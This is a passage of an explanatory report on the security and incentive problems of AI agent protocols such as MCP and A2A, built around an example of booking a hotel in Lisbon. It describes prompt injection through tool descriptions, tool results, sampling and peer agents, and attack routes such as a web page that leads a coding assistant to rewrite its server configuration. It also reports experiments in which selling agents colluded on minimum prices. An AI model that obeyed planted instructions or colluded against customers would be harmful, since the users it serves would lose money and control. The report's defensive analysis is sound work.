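The doubling from 26.4% to 52.8% is surprising because the tools, the planted text and the prompting strategy were the same in both conditions. Maloyan and Namiot attribute it to the lack of isolation between servers and the lack of any record of where text came from. But directly connected tools usually lack both too, and the experiment doesn't show which part of the MCP setup made the models more likely to follow the planted text. Most of the scenarios come from two older benchmarks, and the paper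 doesn't define a common test for success. The effect needs replication before anyone treats it as a property of the protocol.

Sampling lets a server ask the host's model to answer a prompt, and the server can put its own text in the user role. None of the three host applications that Maloyan and Namiot examined showed users the difference between that text and their own. The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling, according to Model Context Protocol, but deprecated features keep working for at least twelve months.

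Attacks also succeeded more often when the agent had more servers. With one server compromised, the success rate rose from 47.8% when the agent had only that server to 78.3% when it had five.

In "The Dark Side of LLMs" (2025), Matteo Lupinacci and colleagues compared how models responded to a malicious command given directly and to the same command from a peer agent. In a version of the study that covered 17 models, seven were vulnerable to direct prompt injection and 14 were vulnerable when the request came through another agent. These figures count models, not attempts, so they aren't comparable with the percentages above. They suggest that models trained to resist malicious commands from users had not learned to resist them as well from other agents. The agents all belonged to one system, and the study didn't test companies dealing with each other over A2A.

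All these models are now old. Newer ones resist single attempts much better, though the tests differ too much to give a clean trend. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reports results on a set of strong prompt injection attacks from the security company Gray Swan. One attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, but at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 63.0%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be

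1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ

or about 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred. The lower observed figures mean that some scenarios held up under repeated attack. Still, an attacker can plant text in a hundred hotel listings almost as cheaply as in one. Anthropic has since replaced that model, and its successors may do better. But weaker models remain in use because they are cheap, and Louck and colleagues' hidden text worked in most trials on the small Gemini models in Google's sample payment code.

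### Training a model to rank its sources

Model developers can train a model to give some sources more weight than others. In "The Instruction Hierarchy" (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text returned by tools. They trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which a lower-ranked source contradicted a higher one, and rewarded it for ignoring the lower one. The model became much more resistant to attacks, including kinds left out of its training. It performed almost as well as before on ordinary tasks, though it sometimes refused harmless requests.

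This training has almost no downside for the user, since the model answers as fast as before. But it relies on ranks that the host assigns, and the host can assign them badly. Wang and colleagues used MCP's published sample code, which puts tool descriptions in the system prompt, alongside the developer's own instructions. A model trained to trust the system prompt above everything else would then give a poisoned description the same trust. The same problem arises at the hotel when the travel company's message has the user role.

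Training doesn't guarantee that an agent will make this distinction either. In "The Attacker Moves Second" (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including some based on training. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences over 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A defence can therefore look stronger on a fixed benchmark like MCPTox than it would against an attacker who adapts to it.

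### Planning before reading

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich took another approach in "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" (2025). Their system, CaMeL, doesn't try to make the model resist planted instructions. It keeps the model that makes decisions from reading them. For Ana's trip, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads only Ana's request and writes a short program: search for hotels in Lisbon, take the cheapest suitable room, check that it costs at most €600, and book it.
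2. A separate model reads the hotel listings and extracts values such as the price. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything the listings tell it to do.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks a policy, for example that Ana's card details may go only to the hotel she is booking.

CaMeL protects Ana from instructions in the data. An instruction in a listing to cancel other bookings has no effect, because the program has no such step. CaMeL doesn't protect her from false data, such as a listing that wrongly shows a room as withdrawn, because this changes a value that the program needs.

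On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Some tasks don't suit the method. For example, if Ana says "do whatever the hotel's email asks", the planner can't write the program without reading the email.

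The planner also reads tool descriptions to learn which tools exist. A malicious instruction in one of them would reach the model that CaMeL is meant to shield. CaMeL therefore needs another way to vet tool descriptions before it can safely handle servers from unknown parties.

### Tracking where information may flow

CaMeL's record of where values came from is an example of information-flow control, which can also work without a fixed plan. The host labels each piece of text as trusted (1) or untrusted (0). Anything the agent produces from several pieces gets the lowest of their labels:

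t = min(t₁, …, tₙ)

A single email from a stranger is enough to make the result untrusted. The host can then forbid certain actions or ask the user first. For instance, the hotel's agent could still draft a reply after reading the email but couldn't issue a refund without the manager's approval. A second label for confidential data can stop card numbers from going to the exchange-rate server.

After one web search, the agent's whole conversation may count as untrusted, and the host would have to ask the user about nearly everything. Fides, a system that Manuel Costa, Boris Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe in "Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control" (2025), reduces this problem. It can store untrusted text in a variable hidden from the planning model, so the rest of the conversation stays trusted.

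Maloyan and Namiot measured what simpler controls on flows between servers cost:

| Rule for data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allow it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP supposedly asks the user by default, and the paper gives its task completion rate as 87.4%. Yet its reported success rate for attacks across servers is 8.7%, the same as under the strict rule. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so AttestMCP may not achieve both the low attack rate and the high completion rate. The results also assume that users read permission requests carefully, and the studies of Android and browser warnings suggest that many won't.

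Adding one sentence to the prompt that told the model not to pass data between servers without permission lowered the attack success rate from 61.3% to 47.2%. That reduction is worth having, but it is too small to rely on for protecting a payment tool.

### Pinning and signing tool descriptions

A host can pin a tool's description by storing its hash when the user approves the tool. If the server later sends a different description, its hash won't match the stored one, and the host can block the tool until someone reviews it. The host should pin each tool separately, because MCP lets a server show different tools to callers with different permissions, and a hash of the whole list would raise false alarms.

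Signing adds a check on who wrote the text. ETDI, a 2025 proposal by Manish Bhatt, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Idan Habler, would give each tool a signed, versioned definition and require new approval when it changes. Companies can also check all their connections at a single gateway. Microsoft's draft specification *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) describes one that detects changed tool definitions, signs messages and scans responses. Microsoft's guidance for its Azure cloud also recommends a registry that pins tool definitions, according to Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026).

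The check takes very little computing time. AttestMCP's certificates and message authentication codes, which require more computation than a simple hash, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the certificate. The greater burden is on users' time, because honest developers often improve their descriptions and each edit can lead to another question for the user.

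Pinning only stops changes made to a description after it is approved. If the text was already malicious when the manager approved it, the host will pin the malicious version. A server can also leave its description alone and put the instruction in a result, which can't be pinned because results have to vary to be useful. Even with AttestMCP, instructions in data the agent had legitimately fetched still worked in 18.4% of cases. Maloyan and Namiot accept that no protocol can fix this.

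### What a protocol could carry

MCP already has some fields that hosts could use, called tool annotations, which can state whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, and whether it deals with outside parties. If the server omits them, the host should assume the tool can change data, destroy it, and deal with outside parties. Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted, since a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use information it can't trust, and the project settled on calling the annotations hints.

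By March 2026, developers had proposed five sets of additions to MCP's annotations. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, would mark trust and sensitivity. A working group was also considering annotations on tool results as well as on tool definitions. A host could use these marks to detect when a stranger's text has entered a session and then apply stricter approval rules. The July 2026 revision included none of these changes. Even if MCP adopts them, annotations don't make a model better at resisting planted instructions, according to the Model Context Protocol post.

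Output schemas may help keep instructions out of tool results. A server can declare that its exchange-rate tool returns a single number, and the client can reject anything else, which leaves no room for an instruction. This works well for prices and dates but poorly for emails, and clients SHOULD perform the check but are not required to. Servers SHOULD also send the same data as text for older clients, so a host has to make sure that its model gets the checked version.

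The defences divide the work between protocol and agent quite differently:

| Defence | What a protocol could carry | What depends on the receiving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources | The author of each passage | Giving each passage the right rank; a model that respects it |
| Planning before reading | Schemas for results | Almost everything: the planner, the isolated reader and the policy checks |
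| Tracking information | Labels for trust and confidentiality | Combining the labels and blocking forbidden actions |
| Pinning and signing | Version, hash and signature | Remembering what the user approved, and stopping when it changes |

Labels become less reliable when they pass between companies. Within one company, the host can attach them itself. Over A2A, the hotel's agent would receive them from the travel company's agent, which might be dishonest or might have mistaken a stranger's text for Ana's. If Ana's assistant signed her original request and the travel company passed it on unchanged, the hotel's agent could separate that request from everything added along the way. It would still have to decide what to do with the additions, and it couldn't ignore them all, because one might be the correct arrival date.

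## How secure are the systems in use, and whose job is it to secure them?

The protocols leave most protections to the people who build and run the software, so a system's safety depends on what those people have done. Several security companies have tried to measure this, mostly for MCP servers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counts servers that anyone can reach online. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes a smaller search of the same kind by Knostic. Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) and Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* examine published code instead.

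| Survey | Method | Number examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Internet scan, 24–28 April 2026, which asked each server what it offered | 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses | All answered without a login, because the scan counted no others |
| Goldberg | Search engine for connected devices, then a check by hand | 1,862 found, 119 checked | All 119 listed their tools without a login |
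| Skverer | A language model read the introductory files of code repositories; published October 2025 | 5,205 repositories, about 30% of which were not real servers | 53% use fixed keys or tokens; 8.5% use OAuth |
| Trend Micro | AI search for flaws in code repositories, with further checks | Over 19,000 repositories | An estimated 3.1% to 8.6% contain exploitable flaws |

### Servers that answer strangers

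Among the open servers, Censys found 1,056 services that allowed direct database queries and 687 that allowed control of the machine they ran on. About 90 had a tool with a name like `run_command`, and nine seemed to handle payments. By 6 May, Censys's total count had passed 21,000, but it had only begun collecting data on 24 April, so much of the rise probably came from finding servers that already existed.

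Neither search shows what share of MCP servers are open. A server that required a token would have refused the scanner and gone uncounted, so the 12,520 could be nearly all public servers or a small minority of them. Knostic's 119 out of 119 has the same problem, because its researchers looked for servers that respond without a login. A scanner could help estimate the share by also counting the servers that refuse it, since a server that follows MCP's authorization rules answers a missing token with a 401 and publishes the location of its authorization server.

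Censys also reports that 89.4% of the services used the March 2025 version of MCP, which the project had replaced twice by then. The figure may reflect the version Censys's scanner proposed rather than the newest one the servers supported, because in MCP's handshake at the time, a server normally accepted the client's proposed version if it supported it.

An open server isn't always vulnerable. A tool called `shell_exec` may be a dummy, or may require a personal token when called. Of the 12,520 services, 1,141 offered nothing. Censys thinks one server that seemed to leak a company's database settings and API keys was most likely a honeypot (a decoy that attracts attackers) or a fabricated test. Other servers are probably open on purpose. The scan found 388 that deal with news and media, and a server that returns public headlines has little need to identify its readers.

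Confirming how many servers were vulnerable would have required calling the tools. Neither research team did this, because a call could have changed or deleted somebody's data.

Requiring a login doesn't stop prompt injection either. Censys describes a May 2025 demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs planted instructions in a public GitHub issue. An agent read them through the GitHub MCP server and revealed information about its user's private repositories.

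Operators also can't rely on obscurity for protection. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined 14 days of logs from one small web host with a few little-visited sites and found that outsiders were already probing it for MCP servers and AI assistant credentials.

For A2A, the nearest comparison is a search by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues that collected 310 Agent Cards, a small sample for conclusions about security. A card can list login methods, but a researcher would have to contact the agent to learn whether it enforces them.

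### Keys and flaws in published code

Skverer's study mainly measured how MCP servers log in to the services behind them, so its 8.5% figure isn't the share of servers that use OAuth to check their callers. If the hotel ran a server that looked up guests in a customer database, knowing how the server logs in to the database wouldn't tell us whether it checks who is asking.

The developer may also have no choice. Some outside services don't support OAuth, so servers that connect to them have to use API keys, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). Skverer found that 79% of servers with API keys read them from environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. Under MCP's own rules, local servers should take their credentials from the environment.

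The language model could not identify the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. Excluding those and the servers that need no credentials, OAuth's share is 8.5 / (8.5 + 53), or about 14%. The number of real servers was probably between 3,600 and 3,800, not 5,205. The model classified servers from their documentation, which may not match the code.

Even at 14%, fixed keys are far more common than OAuth. They are a risk because they last a long time and people seldom replace them, so a thief can keep using one until somebody notices. Astrix has a commercial interest in this risk because it sells products that manage such keys, but the risk is still real.

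Trend Micro looked for ordinary programming mistakes, such as SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip database commands into a field meant for data. Only 4.1% of the flaws its AI flagged were exploitable, so a survey that reported the raw output of a similar tool could overstate the number of exploitable flaws by a factor of about 24.

### The dispute over local servers

In April 2026, the security company OX Security published research on how an MCP host starts a server on its own computer. The host reads a command, such as `python myapp.py`, from a configuration, and MCP's software kit runs it.

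OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that the kit runs whatever command it receives. If the command deletes files instead of starting a server, the kit returns an error only after the files are gone.

On a person's own laptop this is mostly harmless, because anyone who can edit the configuration could usually run the command anyway. It becomes dangerous when an outsider can choose the command. For example, if the hotel's booking system had a public web form for adding MCP servers, a stranger could type in a command and run it on the hotel's computer.

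OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways in:

- **Open forms.** LangFlow, a program for building AI applications, gave a session token to any visitor, who could then add a server with any command. The researchers found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet.
- **Weak filters.** Flowise allowed only certain commands. One of them was `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages but also accepts another command as an argument.
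- **Prompt injection.** A malicious web page could lead the coding program Windsurf to rewrite its own MCP configuration, and the new command ran without any further action by the user. Other coding assistants asked for at least one approval.
- **Hidden options.** Letta's website offered only remote servers, but the software behind it also accepted local ones. The researchers altered the request that their browser sent and ran commands on the company's live servers.

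The researchers ran commands on six live platforms. They also submitted a harmless test package to 11 directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it without a security review.

Their figure of 200,000 servers is much less well supported than these demonstrations. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* counts over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but gives no method for the larger number. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the researchers extrapolated it from the 7,000, which implies a multiplier of about 29 that the article doesn't explain. Neither number shows how many servers let an outsider influence their startup command, which this attack requires.

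Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes the company's statement to the researchers, which rejects the report because the attack needs "explicit user permission for the file change". The mention of a file suggests that the answer was about coding assistants, which usually ask before they edit a configuration. The answer doesn't fit LangFlow, where the attacker needed no one else's approval.

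VentureBeat gives a broader argument for Anthropic's position. The kit is meant to start any program its user wants, so anyone who controls its configuration is by definition allowed to run commands on that machine. Restricting the commands would either break this function or move the problem into the program the kit starts.

The researchers take the Flowise case as proof that each product's own filter isn't enough, but an official list of allowed commands would have had the same hole if it included `npx`. Their better suggestions avoid this problem. Developers could define complete commands in advance and let users choose only from those, or the kit could refuse unknown commands until the developer sets a flag called `allow_unsafe_command_execution`.

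The flag seems well worth adding. The kit would still do its job, and developers who pass a visitor's input straight to it would be forced to notice the risk. But the flag would have done little for Windsurf's users, because Windsurf is supposed to run whatever servers its user configures and would have had to turn the flag on.

Nine days after the researchers first contacted it in January, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers. As of 1 May, according to VentureBeat, it had not changed how the kits start those servers. Some product makers did more. LiteLLM, DocsGPT and Bisheng released fixes, and Upsonic added a warning. LangFlow's maintainers received the report on 11 January and directly acknowledged it on 18 March.

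### Official advice

The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance for organisations in May, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). It covers MCP as it stood before the July revision, so its warnings about hijacked sessions now apply only to older versions. Most of its other warnings still hold.

One gap is in how approval works. Some hosts can't turn a user's approval into a lasting rule, and an approved server can often add new abilities, or change a tool's description, without alerting the user. If the payment company adds a refund tool to its server, the hotel's agent may be able to use it before the manager knows it exists.

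Audit logs are another weak point, since MCP offers only basic guidance on logging and many implementations record little or nothing. If Ana disputes her €540 charge, the hotel needs to know which agent called `charge_card`, for what amount, and who approved it. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, plus a hash of the result where feasible. Such a log would also hold guests' details, so the hotel would have to protect it as carefully as its bookings.

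The agency also criticises the lack of required rules for renewing and revoking tokens, and the lack of a way for MCP programs to exchange permissions based on a person's role. It warns about servers being used beyond their original purpose. For example, a developer might put a weather server online without restrictions, and somebody might later connect it to sensitive data.

Its nine recommendations would look roughly like this at the hotel:

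| Recommendation | What the hotel would do | Can it act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose supported software | Avoid servers whose developers have stopped maintaining them | Yes |
| Set boundaries | Keep the exchange-rate tool away from guests' records | Yes |
| Validate parameters | Reject a charge with a missing or absurd amount | Yes |
| Isolate tools | Block each tool from files and networks it doesn't need | Yes |
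| Sign messages and give them an expiry time | Let the payment company detect altered or repeated requests | No, the payment company has to check them |
| Filter outputs | Inspect each result before another tool or agent uses it | Yes |
| Log activity | Record every tool call and send alerts to security staff | Yes, for its own systems |
| Track and patch flaws | Keep a list of its servers and their versions | Yes, once a fix exists |
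| Scan the network | Find servers that staff installed without permission | Yes |

This advice is sensible, and the hotel could follow nearly all of it without waiting for anyone else. But it is a lot of work for a small hotel, which may have no staff who understand MCP servers. The NSA concludes that MCP's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, consists mostly of questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be fixed or change with each task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

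The project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth rather than write new ones, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It would also study logs that trace an action to the agent that took it and to the human who delegated the authority. Ana's chain has no such record. NIST has since released a summary of the comments it received and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

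NIST also runs a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led standards, open-source agent protocols and research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, so they would have to follow a finished standard only if customers or regulators required it.

### A small protocol or a strict one?

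Anthropic's reply and the NSA's conclusion both leave security largely to developers and operators, but only the NSA treats this as a weakness. There is a good case for keeping a protocol small. HTTP, the web's protocol, lets each site decide whether to require a login. A news server and a payment server need different protection. OAuth and web encryption have also been attacked and repaired for years, whereas a new security system for agents would start with flaws nobody had found yet.

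Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark gave the classic argument for this approach in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" (1984). If only the programs at the two ends of a connection have the information needed to perform a function completely, the system between them can't fully provide it. MCP lacks the information to determine whether a guest deserves a refund, so the hotel has to check that itself, whatever the protocol requires.

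Critics reply that people don't use protections they can skip. Merritt Baer, chief security officer at Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat that MCP had shipped with insecure defaults, the same mistake made with every major protocol. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, argued in the same article that a failure recurring across so many independent products is no longer just a developer's mistake.

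The internet scans partly support the critics. Thousands of operators left the optional login off, although nobody knows what share of operators they are or how many had a good reason. A compulsory login may not have changed much, because nobody inspects a server before it goes online, and an operator who ignored an optional chapter of the specification might ignore a compulsory one.

A login rule would also leave many of the problems unsolved. It would limit who could reach the programming flaws that Trend Micro found, but it wouldn't repair them. It wouldn't make outside services accept OAuth in place of fixed keys. It also wouldn't have stopped the researchers who ran commands at Letta, because they were already logged in to an ordinary account.

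Better defaults in the software kits look more promising, because developers get them without reading anything. The database MongoDB is a precedent. In early 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of MongoDB databases that their owners had left open to the internet, and demanded ransoms. Version 3.6, released later that year, accepted connections only from the same computer by default. An MCP kit could refuse internet connections without a login until the developer explicitly allows them. The operator of a news server would add one line to allow them, and the protocol would not need to grow.

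Defaults help less with protections that depend on every party. Suppose an optional rule told agents to pass on a user's spending limit, and each of n parties followed it with probability p. If their choices were independent, the limit would reach the end with probability

pⁿ

With four parties and p = 80%, that is about 41%. Careful companies probably choose careful partners, so the real figure could be higher. But if the travel company's agent drops Ana's limit, the hotel and the payment company can't recover it, however good their own security is.

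If the rule were compulsory, the payment server could reject any charge that arrived without a limit, although the rule wouldn't force the travel company to include one. As long as the field is optional, a payment company that rejected such charges would turn away honest customers whose software never included it, just as clients that insist on signed Agent Cards shut out honest agents. The surveys can't show how often a limit would get lost, because each of them examined servers one at a time. Measuring that would require following requests like Ana's through a whole chain of companies.

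## What do the protocols provide when agents' owners want different things?

Suppose every agent in Ana's chain has proved its identity, her €600 limit arrives intact and nobody is attacking anyone. The travel company's agent finds two places that suit her. Hotel Mirante charges €540 for the two nights and pays the travel company 15% commission, or €81. A nearby guesthouse charges €400 and pays 8%, or €32. The agent recommends Hotel Mirante, and Ana's assistant accepts because the price is under her limit. Compared with booking the guesthouse, the travel company earns €49 more and Ana pays €140 more.

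The travel company's agent did what its owner would want, so no software failed here. Economists call this situation a principal-agent problem, in which one party does a job for another but has its own interests and knows things the other can't see.

### What the specifications cover

This is how A2A's core operations and Agent Card, and MCP's rules for hosts and tools, deal with six matters that come up between agents with different owners:

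| Matter | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Whom an agent serves | The card can name the company that provides the agent; a request has no standard field for the person behind it | The host acts for its user; a server can state its own name |
| Conflicts of interest | No standard field for commissions | No standard tool annotation for commissions |
| Truthfulness | Replies must have a valid format | Clients must distrust a tool's annotations unless they trust the server |
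| Binding promises | An agent can write an offer as text or data, with no standard mark that it is binding | A tool's developer can define an offer as data, with the same limitation |
| Confidentiality | Agents keep their internals private and must not reveal tasks to clients without access | Hosts should get the user's consent before they share data with a server |
| Disputes | Standard errors for technical failures | Errors for failed calls |

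The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a client as something that makes requests "on behalf of a user or another system". But a `SendMessage` request contains only the message, some settings, an optional routing identifier and free-form metadata. A developer can write "acting for Ana" or "paid by the hotel" in the metadata, but other companies' software isn't required to support it.

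A2A defines nine errors of its own. One of them, for invalid responses, covers replies that break the format. A false reply can still be valid, as when a hotel's agent says "Our cheapest double costs €540" while the hotel has an empty one at €310.

Because A2A keeps each agent's internals private, the travel company's agent can hide its commission rates. The same privacy keeps the hotel from learning the most Ana would pay, so a rule that made agents disclose everything would hurt her too.

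### Beliefs or promises

Designers of earlier agent languages tried to give each message an agreed meaning. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, defined 22 types of message, such as `inform`, `request`, `propose` and `refuse`. In simplified form, Hotel Mirante's agent could have sent this one:

```
(inform
  :sender    hotel-mirante
  :receiver  travel-company
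  :ontology  hotel-booking
  :content   "cheapest double, 12-14 June: EUR 540")
```

FIPA defined `inform` in terms of what the sender believes. If s is the sender, r the receiver and φ the statement, s may send the message only if

Bₛφ ∧ ¬Bₛ(Bifᵣφ ∨ Uifᵣφ)

The first part means the sender believes φ. The second means the sender doesn't think the receiver already has a view on φ, whether firm (Bif) or tentative (Uif). The message is intended to make the receiver believe φ too. A hotel that knows of a cheaper double therefore violates the standard when it sends this message.

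Munindar Singh objected in "Agent Communication Languages" (1998) that outsiders can't check what an agent believes, so they can't test whether it follows such a standard. The objection is at least as strong for language models, which have no explicit list of beliefs to inspect. The travel company would also need access to the hotel's model, which A2A doesn't give it. FIPA's rule also assumes that agents are sincere, which is risky when a seller is stating a price.

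Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. In notation from later work on the idea, a commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promise:

C(Hotel Mirante, travel company, €310 paid by 18:00, ground-floor double for 12–14 June)

Anyone who can see the messages, the payment and the room can work out what has become of it:

| Event | Status of the commitment |
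|---|---|
| The hotel sends the offer | Conditional |
| 18:00 passes without payment | Expired |
| The travel company pays at 17:40 | The hotel now owes the room |
| Ana gets a ground-floor double | Kept |
| Ana gets a room on the fourth floor | Broken |
| The travel company agrees to a different room | Released |

If the hotel's agent sends the message "We can do a ground-floor double for €310" over A2A today, the recipient can't be sure whether it is news about availability, a rough quote or an offer the hotel must honour. FIPA's message types would easily settle this, because `inform` and `propose` are separate types. Its sincerity rule would help much less, because it would forbid lying but nobody could prove a lie from the message alone.

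Commitments would give a payment company or a court something to check. The checkout that a merchant signs under the Agent Payments Protocol is already close to a commitment for a single purchase. But a commitment covers only what somebody promised, and the travel company never promised Ana the cheapest suitable room. If it had, checking the promise would require a record of which rooms were available at the time.

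### When one side has the better negotiator

An agent can lose money for its owner without anybody lying or breaking a promise. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost and only the buyer's knew the budget. To measure the cost of a weaker agent, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model:

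| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from the retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0% to 5.1% |
| Strong | Weak | 11.3% to 17.4% |

In dollar terms, buyers with weak agents paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weak agents received 7% to 14% less. Homes dominate these figures, since the average payment was about $1.4 million, so the discounts are a better guide to what might happen with a hotel room.

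A similar gap appeared when agents traded people's own belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of its employees, then bought and sold for them with a budget of $100 per person and no human involvement in the bargaining. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. In two parallel runs that didn't lead to real exchanges, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

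Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals made by the two models average scores of 4.05 and 4.06. If Ana's assistant routinely paid a few euros too much, she probably wouldn't notice either. The participants were colleagues selling unwanted belongings, and Anthropic points out that companies would put agents under very different incentives.

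Knowing more about what the other side wants doesn't necessarily help an agent negotiate. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents their counterparts' preferences. The agents modelled these accurately but didn't reliably use them to get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements. A protocol field for preferences would therefore do little for Ana, and a hotel could do well by opening with a high price.

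Her spending limit can also work against her. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. This is partly because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can only close a deal at a discount. But some agents also told the seller their budget when asked and then accepted prices above retail.

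This conflicts with passing Ana's €600 limit down the chain so that every agent can respect it. A hotel that knows the limit could charge the full €600. It would be safer for the payment company to know the limit and the hotel to know only that the charge falls within it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes cryptographic methods for this kind of claim, such as proving that an account has enough money without revealing its balance.

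### Fast offers and false awards

An assistant that works only for Ana can still choose badly. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked questions, and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. They measured a customer's gain from a purchase as

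U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the need met and P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, so a customer whose order lacks one required item loses the whole price.

When the search returned the three best matches, the strongest models brought customers' total gains close to the maximum. Gains were lower with an ordinary search and fell further as the list of results grew. Going from three results to a hundred cut total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

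The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to mistakes by their agents rather than to conflicting incentives, but sellers can exploit an agent's tendency to take the first offer. If hotels learn that the fastest reply wins, Hotel Mirante has more reason to buy a faster server than to lower its price. A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying first by holding all offers until a deadline and releasing them together. A message could state the deadline, but a trusted party would have to hold the offers.

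In another test, some businesses tried to manipulate the agents by adding false claims to their descriptions, such as invented awards, made-up customer numbers or warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more money to businesses with fake awards and reviews. Software that only blocks planted instructions would let a fake award through, just as it would let through the false room listing.

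Agents can sometimes catch a liar by comparing sources. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose between options using reports from four sources whose information partly overlapped. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not warned. As that rate rose, the company's Mythos 5 model stayed near 85% accuracy in choosing routes, while its Sonnet models fell to 62%. Even a very good model can't catch a lie this way unless its sources overlap. If Ana's assistant learns about Lisbon's hotels from only one travel company, it has nothing to check a false report against, so asking a second company may help her more than a better model would.

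### Hotels that stop competing

Customers can lose out even when every agent serves its owner well. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product. Each had the same wholesale cost and tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents that couldn't send messages still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

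A2A could give competing hotels this kind of private channel, but the experiment suggests that closing it wouldn't be enough to stop them from coordinating. Declaring whom each agent serves wouldn't help either, because everyone already knows. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, so hotels whose agents come from different suppliers may find it harder to coordinate.

Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing on prices but allows them to follow each other's published prices. An authority could use agents' message logs to prove an agreement, but would have much more difficulty acting against hotels whose agents had only read a price list.

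### Sharing what there isn't enough of

Several users can also compete for something they all need. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In some runs, one agent, called the coordinator, acted for all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to communicate. The two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, got these results in three of the four settings:

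| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | Separate agents that can talk (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of released changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

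In the fourth setting, groups ordered food together or booked restaurants and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

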